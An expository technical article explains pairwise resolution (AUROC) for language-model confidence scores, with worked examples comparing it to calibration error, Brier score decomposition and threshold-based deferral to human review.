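# Pairwise resolution: measuring whether a model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones

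## What pairwise resolution measures and how it is computed

People use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to answer factual questions, write code and solve mathematical problems. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Researchers and developers therefore often attach a confidence to each answer. This is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct.

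People may want a model's confidence score to work as a probability, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. This property is called calibration. They may also want the score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, which is called discrimination. Pairwise resolution is one way to measure discrimination.

Pairwise resolution is computed by comparing the confidence of every correct answer with that of every incorrect answer. The score is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. A score of 100% means this is true of every pair, and 50% is what chance would give. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity as the win rate of a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

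### Correct answers and where confidence comes from

Each answer must be marked correct or incorrect before pairs can be formed. Researchers compare multiple-choice answers with the answer key and run tests on code. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026), a study of how to combine answers from many models, counts a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, even if it looks nothing like the reference solution. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the program always works. Free-text answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Sarfati and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether an answer matches. All these methods make some mistakes, and each mistake puts an answer on the wrong side of its pairs. *MARGIN* also excludes answers that could not be marked either way. Counting them as incorrect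 would put possibly correct answers on the incorrect side.

The simplest source of confidence is verbalized confidence, a number the model writes in its output. Armstrong prompts the model for a solution and then for a confidence from 0 to 100, which he divides by 100. This works with any model because it needs only the output text.

A second source lies in the probabilities from which the model generates its text. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, multiply the probabilities of all *n* tokens in a response and take the *n*th root, so that a long response does not score low merely for being long. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, instead measure how concentrated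 the distribution is at each step, for example by the logarithm of the highest probability, and average that over the response. In fact-checking the relevant tokens can be very few. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, add up the probability on tokens that mean "true", do the same for "false", and take the difference between the totals. (If the two most probable tokens express the same verdict, they set the score to its maximum of 1.)

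The formula used to compute confidence can change how answers are ranked. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) prove that when a model returns a probability for each of three or more options, the largest probability and an entropy-based confidence can order answers differently. Suppose one answer comes with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0.00, and another with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second is more confident by largest probability, but the first is more confident by entropy, which measures how spread out the whole distribution is. Pairwise resolution therefore depends on both the model and the formula used to compute its confidence.

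Agreement between repeated samples is another measure of confidence. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how many responses give the same answer. Sarfati and colleagues draw ten responses per question and use the share that gives the most common answer as the confidence score. Using agreement to choose between answers to one question ranks them by popularity, so a correct answer will lose to a more common wrong one.

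The last kind is P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Taubenfeld and colleagues append to the finished answer a request to rate it 0 or 1, then read the probability of the token "1" instead of the printed digit. This probability is graded, so it can rank many answers that would tie if each were scored only 0 or 1.

### The formula and a worked example

Call two answers a mixed pair if exactly one of them is correct. Let *M* be the set of mixed pairs under study, and in each pair let *i* be the correct answer and *j* the incorrect one, with confidences *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ. Pairwise resolution is

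$$R = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i > c_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } c_i = c_j \\ 0 & \text{if } c_i < c_j \end{cases}$$

Pairwise resolution uses only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, because in any other pair neither answer is the better choice. A tie in confidence earns half a point, because a fair coin flip would pick the correct answer half the time.

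Suppose a model has given six answers. The three correct ones have confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the three incorrect ones 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Six answers make fifteen pairs. Three of these hold two correct answers and three hold two incorrect ones, which leaves nine mixed pairs:

| Correct answer | against 0.90 | against 0.80 | against 0.60 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
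| 0.90 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The credits add up to 6.5, and 6.5 / 9 is 72%.

Stated confidences tend to be round numbers, so ties are common, and published scores may not be comparable if they treat ties differently. Leaving the tied pair out would give 6 / 8, or 75%, and counting it as a loss would give 6 / 9, or 67%. Taubenfeld and colleagues print a formula that credits only strict wins, so a model with the same confidence on every answer would score 0%, compared with 50% under the half-credit rule.

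### The same number as an area under a curve

Most papers report this quantity as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from imagining a threshold. A user accepts every answer whose confidence is at or above the threshold and rejects the rest, and then lowers the threshold step by step. At each step the user notes what share of the correct answers and what share of the incorrect answers have got through. For the six answers the steps are these:

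| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the incorrect share on the horizontal axis and the correct share on the vertical, starting at the origin and joining the points with straight lines. The area under it divides into three strips, each 1/3 wide. The curve rises from 1/3 to 2/3 across the first strip, for an average height of 1/2, and stays at 2/3 across the second and at 1 across the third. The total area is 1/3 × (1/2 + 2/3 + 1) = 13/18, which is again 72%.

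The two values match because adding up the strips adds up the same nine credits, one column of the earlier table at a time. Each strip belongs to one incorrect answer, and its height is the share of correct answers with higher confidence. Where a correct answer ties with the incorrect one, the line runs diagonally and cuts off half a step, which is the half point for a tie.

The same quantity appears in the Mann–Whitney test, which is used to check whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The test's statistic *U* is the total credit, 6.5 here. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. To compute *U* without listing pairs, we rank all six answers from lowest to highest confidence and give tied answers their average rank. The correct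 answers then have ranks 2, 4.5 and 6, which sum to 12.5. Subtracting the smallest possible sum of three ranks, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, gives 6.5. With thousands of answers, this is much faster than comparing millions of pairs.

Pairwise resolution equals AUROC when a researcher compares every correct answer in a set with every incorrect one. If the researcher uses only some of these pairs, such as pairs of answers to the same question, the formula for *R* still applies, but the result is no longer the AUROC of the whole set.

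### Other names for the score

Medical researchers call this measure the c-statistic, or concordance. *Perioperative risk scores* defines it as the probability that a patient who went on to have the outcome had a higher predicted risk than one who did not. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, list it under discrimination, separately from calibration, and report a value of 0.81 for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The related term C-index comes from survival analysis, where some patients leave a study before anyone knows their outcome. In that setting, the statistic no longer equals the area under the curve. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* traces the idea to the two-alternative forced-choice experiment, in which an observer has to pick which of two stimuli contains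 the signal.

The closest parallel to the language-model case is psychological research on metacognition, people's ability to judge their own performance. Psychologists distinguish a type 1 curve, which describes how well a person tells one stimulus from another, from a type 2 curve, which describes how well the person's confidence separates correct from incorrect responses. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, build the type 2 curve with the same threshold sweep. On a four-point rating scale, they first count ratings of 2 and above as high confidence, then 3 and above, then 4 alone. The area under the curve is the type-2 AUROC. An older measure, the gamma coefficient, is wins minus losses divided by wins plus losses (for the six answers, (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5). Fleming and Lau prefer type-2 AUROC because gamma shifts with a person's general readiness to give high ratings,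 while type-2 AUROC in theory should not. However, the same person will have a higher type-2 AUROC on an easy task than on a hard one.

General overconfidence can affect pairwise resolution when most ratings are at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports type-2 AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for small language models asked for a numerical confidence, and attributes them to the 3 to 13% of responses that were below the ceiling. For example, if a model states 100 on every correct answer and on 90% of incorrect ones, it ranks the correct answer higher in 10% of mixed pairs and ties in the rest. Ties count as half, so its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 55%, which is above chance even though the model gives most answers the same confidence.

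Papers on language models use other names. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses "correctness AUROC" for how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and warns readers not to confuse it with diagnostic AUROC, which measures how well sick patients are separated from healthy ones. "Pairwise resolution" is Armstrong's term. He uses it for pairs of different models that answer the same task, but the same arithmetic applies to any other set of mixed pairs.

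### Three sets of pairs, three decisions

Which answers meet in a pair is a choice of the researcher, and it decides what the score is good for.

When one model answers many questions once each, as is usual in a benchmark, every mixed pair consists of answers to different questions. This design suits the decision of when to abstain. Brom and Weigang describe a gate that lets the model act alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes every other case to a person. The same threshold applies to all questions, so the gate works well only if correct answers to some questions have higher confidence than incorrect answers to others. Confidence that reflects only how hard each question is, and nothing about the particular answer, is enough for this purpose and can score very well. Psychologists usually guard against this by holding task difficulty roughly constant, as Fleming and Lau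 assume throughout, but benchmark questions vary a great deal in difficulty.

We can also have the model answer the same question many times and compare only those answers, in order to choose which one to keep. A measure of difficulty doesn't help with this choice, because the difficulty is the same for every sample. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On one question, nine responses are correct and all ten have confidence 1. On the other, one response is correct and all ten have confidence 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. Taubenfeld and colleagues construct a similar case in which the confidence is perfectly calibrated but still does not help choose a sample.

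Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relation into a formula. If a fraction λ of all mixed pairs comes from within a question, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The example from Zhou and colleagues has 10 correct and 10 incorrect responses, which form 100 mixed pairs. Eighteen of these pairs lie within a question, and all 18 are ties. The correct response scores higher in 81 of the 82 pairs across questions. The formula therefore gives an AUROC of 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9. With one answer per question, no pairs lie within a question, so λ is zero and even a high AUROC includes no comparison between answers to the same question. Bulut concludes that such an AUROC cannot by itself show that a signal carries information about the particular attempt.

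Scores computed within questions also need a rule for combining questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all the pairs, so a question with five correct and five incorrect samples contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine correct and one incorrect contributes 9. Zhou and colleagues compute a score per question and average those equally. If the model's score is 20 out of 25 on the first question and 4.5 out of 9 on the second, pooling gives 72% and averaging gives 65%. Both approaches ignore questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because those have no pairs to compare. A good ranking also does not guarantee a good final choice if the user takes a confidence-weighted vote instead of the top-ranked sample. Zhou and colleagues describe five responses in which the correct one has confidence 2 and four copies of the same wrong answer have confidence 1 each. The ranking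 is perfect, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2.

The remaining design compares different models on one question to decide which model to believe. Two models may use the confidence scale differently, a problem that cannot occur within a single model. Suppose model A has confidence 0.95 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, while model B has 0.70 and 0.60. Each ranks its own answers perfectly. But whenever only one of them is right, A has the higher confidence, so the pairwise resolution is the share of those cases in which A is right. If B is more accurate, that share is below 50%. Armstrong found a score below 50% on one coding benchmark with a pool of 18 models.

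### Expected calibration error

Calibration needs a separate measure, most commonly expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration matters whenever someone uses the confidence as a probability. For example, Brom and Weigang show that with a calibrated confidence, the cheapest gate accepts an answer only when its confidence is above 1 − (cost of a human review / cost of a wrong action). If a wrong action costs twenty times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95, but the calculation holds only if answers with 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time.

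To compute ECE, sort the *N* answers into bins by confidence. In each bin *b*, with *n*_b answers, take the gap between the share of answers that are correct and their mean confidence, and average the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Armstrong uses ten bins of equal width. The six answers from the worked example then fall into four of them, with a value on a boundary going into the higher bin:

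| Bin | Answers | Share correct | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is (3 × 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.408, a large error of about 41 percentage points. Half the answers are correct, but the mean confidence is 0.81.

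The ECE depends on the number of bins. The same six answers give 0.308 with five bins and 0.425 with fifteen, the number Brom and Weigang use. Brom and Weigang add that ECE is too high when the bins hold few answers, as they do here. Riley and colleagues warn medical researchers that changing the number of groups can hide miscalibration, and ask for a smooth calibration curve as well. Pairwise resolution uses only the order of the confidences, so it is 72% for these six answers regardless of the number of bins.

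## Why ranking and calibration are different properties

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still rank its answers no better than chance, or rank them perfectly and still have a large calibration error. Two hypothetical models, each of which answers 70% of questions correctly, show that both are possible.

The constant model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. All its answers fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the share correct are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Every mixed pair is a tie, so its pairwise resolution is 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this case to show that a calibrated model's confidence may not help identify which of its answers are right. They add that predicting the overall accuracy on a dataset every time can push ECE toward zero. Weather forecasters, who call calibrated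 forecasts "reliable", have long known this. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if their information content is ignored. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can predict a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly reliable.

The overconfident model attaches 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.98 to each incorrect one. The correct answer wins every mixed pair, so pairwise resolution is 100%. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where the mean confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.987 and the share correct is 0.70. The ECE is therefore about 0.29. (Bins narrow enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99 would give 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.30.)

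### Rescaling the confidence

Pairwise resolution does not measure how overconfident the overconfident model is, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Replacing every confidence *c* with *f*(*c*), where *f* is any strictly increasing function, preserves that order. *f*(*c*ᵢ) > *f*(*c*ⱼ) exactly when *c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ, and the two are equal exactly when *c*ᵢ = *c*ⱼ. Every pair keeps its credit of 1, ½ or 0, so pairwise resolution stays the same.

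ECE can vary widely while the ranking stays perfect. If the overconfident model's incorrect answers all have a confidence of 0 and its correct answers all have the same confidence *a* above 0, the ranking is still perfect and the ECE is 0.7 × (1 − *a*). The ECE is 0 when *a* is 1, 0.35 when *a* is 0.5, and 0.69 when *a* is 0.01.

Developers often correct overconfidence with a rescaling of this kind called temperature scaling. For a single probability *c*, it divides the log-odds, log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), by a positive number *T*. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.98 becomes 0.875. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of P(True) as its confidence measure and reports ECE before and after temperature scaling. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose AUROC was 0.637, scaling cut the ECE from 0.297 to 0.079. In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter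 model, it raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.148. The order of the answers did not change in either case.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC when the confidence is the largest of three or more probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues give it as an example of a change that cannot affect AUROC, which holds when the confidence is a single probability. In the earlier example, one answer has probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0.00, and the other has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At *T* = 2, which here means taking square roots and rescaling them to add up to 1, the largest probabilities become 0.55 and 0.47, so the answer that had the lower confidence now has the higher one.

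A learned correction need not preserve the order either. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use answers already marked correct or incorrect to train a small neural network that takes only the raw confidence score and outputs a probability of being correct. For the verbalized confidence of the model Ministral-3-8B on trivia questions, the network cut the ECE from 39.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and the AUROC stayed at 64.84%. But the network doesn't have to learn an increasing function. With the model Gemma-2-9B, on questions about little-known people and things, a confidence score computed from the model's internal states had an AUROC of 17.5% before the correction and 82.2% after it. The network had almost exactly reversed the order, since a strictly decreasing function turns every win into a loss and replaces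 *R* with 1 − *R*, which would have given 82.5%.

No such function can separate answers that start with the same confidence. The constant model scores 50% under every possible rescaling.

Rounding and clipping, unlike the rescalings above, can give two different confidences the same value. If we round the overconfident model's confidences to the nearest 0.05, they all become 1.00 and its pairwise resolution falls from 100% to 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount preserves its AUROC, but this holds only until some of them reach the top of the scale. In the worked example, the correct answers had confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the incorrect ones had 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. If we add 0.10 to each and clip the results at 1, the correct answer that had 0.95 ties with the incorrect one that had 0.90, and pairwise resolution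 drops from 72% to 67%.

A new tie can also raise the score, because a pair in the wrong order gains half a point when it becomes a tie. Rounding the same six confidences to the nearest 0.25 turns one win and one loss into ties, so the score stays at 72%. If the only new tie were between the correct answer at 0.70 and the incorrect one at 0.80, the score would rise to 78%.

### What perfect calibration implies for the ranking

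Calibration does constrain the ranking if it must hold at every confidence value, not just on average within a bin. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *c* that occurs, a fraction *c* of the answers with that confidence is correct. The accuracy μ then equals the mean confidence.

Draw two answers independently, with confidences *C* and *C*′. Given these confidences, the probability that the answer with *C* is correct and the answer with *C*′ is incorrect is *C*(1 − *C*′). The average of this over all draws is μ(1 − μ). Such a pair earns a credit of 1, ½ or 0, which we can write as ½ + ½ sgn(*C* − *C*′), where sgn is 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. Pairwise resolution is the average credit over mixed pairs:

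$$R = \frac{E\left[C(1-C')\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}(C-C')\right)\right]}{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac12 + \frac{E\left[C(1-C')\,\mathrm{sgn}(C-C')\right]}{2\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The two draws are interchangeable, so swapping *C* and *C*′ cannot change the average on the right. The swap turns *C*(1 − *C*′) into *C*′(1 − *C*) and reverses the sign of sgn(*C* − *C*′). Taking the mean of the two versions gives

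$$E\left[C(1-C')\,\mathrm{sgn}(C-C')\right] = \tfrac12 E\left[\big(C(1-C')-C'(1-C)\big)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C-C')\right] = \tfrac12 E|C-C'|$$

because the expression in the large brackets simplifies to *C* − *C*′, and a number times its own sign is its absolute value. The result is

$$R = \frac12 + \frac{E|C-C'|}{4\mu(1-\mu)}$$

*Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (Wüthrich, 2022) proves an equivalent relation for the Gini index. Insurers and lenders use this index, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are two possible outcomes.

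To test the formula, suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.95 and half have 0.05. Accuracy is 0.5, so 4μ(1 − μ) is 1. Two random draws differ by 0.90 half the time and by 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.45. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. To check this by counting, take 200 such answers. Of the 100 with high confidence, 95 are correct, as are 5 of the 100 with low confidence. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 mixed pairs, with 95 × 95 = 9,025 wins and 950 ties. The credit is 9,025 + 475 = 9,500, or 95%.

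For a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time, the score depends only on how far its confidences lie apart:

| Confidence | Average difference between two draws | Pairwise resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 on half, 0.65 on half | 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.90 on half, 0.50 on half | 0.20 | 74% |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 0.42 | 100% |

The average difference is zero only when *C* always has the same value. Perfectly calibrated confidence therefore scores 50% if it never varies and above 50% if it does. So if a model's confidence varies and its true pairwise resolution is 50% or less, the confidence cannot be perfectly calibrated. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) prove the corresponding result for predictions of any non-negative quantity, such as the size of an insurance claim.

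ECE can be 0 even when a model gives incorrect answers higher confidence than correct ones, because ECE averages within bins. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and assigns confidence 0.74 to correct answers and 0.78 to incorrect ones. With ten bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where the mean confidence is 0.75 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.75. This equals the accuracy, so the ECE is 0. Pairwise resolution is also 0, because the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer.

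The formula uses only the distribution of the scores, not information about which answers were correct. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) calls a value computed this way the "implied AUC". It is reliable only to the extent that the scores are calibrated. For the overconfident model, the implied value is 58%, because 0.99 and 0.98 are so close together, but the actual value is 100%.

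### Murphy's decomposition and the other "resolution"

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) gives a formula for weather forecasts that separates the two. One term in the formula is called "resolution", which is easily confused with pairwise resolution.

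Group the answers by confidence. Let group *k* have confidence *c*ₖ, contain a fraction *w*ₖ of all answers, and have a share *q*ₖ of correct answers. The mean squared error within the group is

$$q_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-q_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The term *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) is the variance of correctness within the group. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) shows, the law of total variance does the rest. The overall variance of correctness, μ(1 − μ), is the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups. Substituting this in gives

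$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a calibration error like ECE, with squared gaps in place of absolute ones, so a low value is good. Murphy resolution measures how far accuracy varies from one confidence level to another, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. These are the values for four models that are all right 70% of the time:

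| Confidence on correct / incorrect answers | Reliability | Murphy resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Pairwise resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.288 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.288 | 100% |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 / 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | 0% |

The constant model has a better Brier score than the overconfident model, even though it cannot rank its answers at all. Someone who chose between them by Brier score alone would reject the model that ranks its answers perfectly.

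The last row shows how the two kinds of resolution differ. This model is certain that its correct answers are wrong and that its incorrect answers are right. Its pairwise resolution is 0, but its Murphy resolution is 0.21, the highest value possible at this accuracy. Murphy resolution is computed from the accuracy of each group, and confidence only determines which answers share a group. Shuffling the confidence levels among the groups therefore never changes Murphy resolution, but it can change pairwise resolution if it changes the groups' order. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that blood cells were cancerous, makes the same point about people. Half of the cells were cancerous, so a participant who judged every cell wrongly with complete confidence would have had the maximum Murphy resolution of 0.25.

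*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies the decomposition to a language model's forecasts on prediction markets, describes Murphy resolution as a measure of "discriminative ability". That description holds when the confidence is calibrated. The share correct in each group then equals the group's confidence, so Murphy resolution is the variance of the confidence. Pairwise resolution, by the formula in the previous section, rises with the average difference between two draws of the confidence. Both therefore measure spread, and Murphy resolution is zero and pairwise resolution is at chance only when the confidence is constant.

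Even so, two measures of spread, Murphy resolution and pairwise resolution, can disagree about which of two calibrated models is better. In an example adapted from *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, one model has three confidence levels, 0 on 17% of its answers, 0.5 on 66% and 1 on 17%. Another has two levels, 0.21 on half its answers and 0.79 on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated and right half the time. The three-level model has the higher Murphy resolution (0.085 against 0.084), but the two-level model has the higher pairwise resolution (79.0% against 78.2%). Delong and Wüthrich prove that such disagreements can arise among calibrated predictions in general. They also show that the two measures must agree if one model is at least as good as the other at every decision threshold.

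Murphy resolution also depends on how confidences are binned. The table above treats 0.98 and 0.99 as separate groups. With ten equal bins, both fall in the same bin, and the overconfident model's Murphy resolution drops from 0.21 to 0. The three terms then add up to 0.292, while the actual Brier score is 0.288. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports similar gaps, 0.003 to 0.006, for verbalized confidence in ten bins. For a probe, a small classifier that estimates correctness from the model's internal activations, the gap was at most 0.001, because the probe's scores lay close together within each bin.

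### Which property matters more

Researchers disagree about which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to publish a calibration score next to its main result. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They argue that the level of confidence itself matters after a model is released, and they call AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment". Users see only the text and tend to act on an answer that sounds certain. In an automated system, the confidence may determine whether the program acts, asks for help or stops.

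Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, choose AUROC because they do not trust the numerical scale of the confidence scores. Verbalized confidence is a number the model makes up, and it is often consistently too high or too low. Agreement between samples is coarse. With two samples, it can only be 0.5 or 1, and ECE would treat that 1 as a probability even though two matching answers hardly amount to certainty. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) raises the same concern about token probabilities, which need not be probabilities that the answer is correct.

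Another argument for ranking is that calibration is easier to repair. In a guide to forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Wüthrich proves the first part in a general form, showing that confidence becomes calibrated when each value is replaced with the share of answers that are correct at that value. This replacement turns the overconfident model's 0.99 into 1 and its 0.98 into 0, which is perfect on every measure, but leaves the constant model unchanged.

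Delong and Wüthrich also raise a technical objection to AUROC, drawn from work by Hand. The harm done by a poor ranking depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. AUROC in effect averages over many possible ratios between the seriousness of these two errors, with weights that depend on the distribution of the model's own confidences. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore judges them under different assumptions about how serious each error is. For this reason Delong and Wüthrich prefer Murphy's measures, though Wüthrich, in an earlier paper, accepts the Gini index, and with it AUROC, for choosing between models that are already calibrated. The objection seems right when AUROC is used to summarize the harm from errors, but it does not apply when AUROC is read simply as the chance that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one.

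Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone will check the confidence against marked answers before using it. If a human review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 20, the threshold from Brom and Weigang is 0.95. Over 100 answers, the overconfident model clears that threshold every time, and its 30 wrong actions cost 600. The constant model never clears it, so all 100 answers go to review, at a cost of 100. But if a developer first marks a sample of the overconfident model's answers and moves the threshold to 0.985, only the 30 incorrect answers go to review, at a cost of 30, which makes that model the best choice instead of the worst.

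A model's confidence must be a calibrated probability when people have to take the number at face value. A user does this when reading that an answer is 80% likely to be right, and an operator does it when setting a threshold from costs with no marked answers to test it on. Calibration also matters when the confidence enters a further calculation. If an agent takes five steps with a confidence of 0.98 in each, multiplying these gives a 90% chance that all five are right. If each step is actually right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance is 17%. Comparing confidences from different models requires a common scale, though not necessarily a calibrated one.

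Ranking is enough when a decision depends only on how answers compare with each other. A team that has time to review 50 answers a day can review the 50 with the lowest confidence, whatever the exact confidence values are. Someone choosing among ten candidate answers from one model can take the one with the highest confidence. Ranking is also enough when answers already marked correct or incorrect are available for setting a threshold. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automatic marking of student work, reports the share of answers that a system can grade by itself while its accuracy stays above a target. Applying the same strictly increasing rescaling to the confidence values and the threshold leaves that share unchanged.

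For such a decision, the ranking near the threshold matters more than the average over all pairs. If the target is 95% accuracy, the three-level model can handle alone the 17% of cases where its confidence is 1. The two-level model has the higher pairwise resolution but can handle none, because even its more confident answers are right only 79% of the time. If the target is 75%, the two-level model can handle half of all cases and the three-level model still only 17%.

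## What a score near chance shows, and what it does not

If correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of confidence, pairwise resolution is 50%, so taking the more confident answer in a mixed pair is no better than choosing at random. Howard (2026) explains in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that every threshold then accepts the same share of both groups. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A threshold that accepts 40% of each group accepts 280 correct and 120 incorrect answers, so accuracy is still 70%. A stricter threshold accepts fewer answers, but they are no more accurate.

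### How much accuracy a higher score buys

How much a higher score helps depends on the shape of the two distributions. A common assumption is that confidence, after some strictly increasing rescaling, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for incorrect answers and mean *d* for correct ones. The difference between a random correct answer and a random incorrect one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

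$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Suppose accuracy is 70% and a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers. The cutoff *t* has to satisfy 0.7 Φ(*d* − *t*) + 0.3 Φ(−*t*) = 0.5, and the accuracy of the kept half is 0.7 Φ(*d* − *t*) / 0.5. For a score of 60%, *d* is 0.36 and *t* is 0.25. The user keeps 54% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, which gives an accuracy of 76%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

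| Pairwise resolution | Accuracy of the kept half | Wrong answers among 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 150 |
| 55% | 73% | 135 |
| 60% | 76% | 120 |
| 70% | 82% | 90 |
| 80% | 88% | 59 |
| 90% | 95% | 26 |

Discarding half the answers at random would already cut the wrong ones from 300 to 150. At a score of 60%, using confidence to choose which half to discard removes only 30 more wrong answers.

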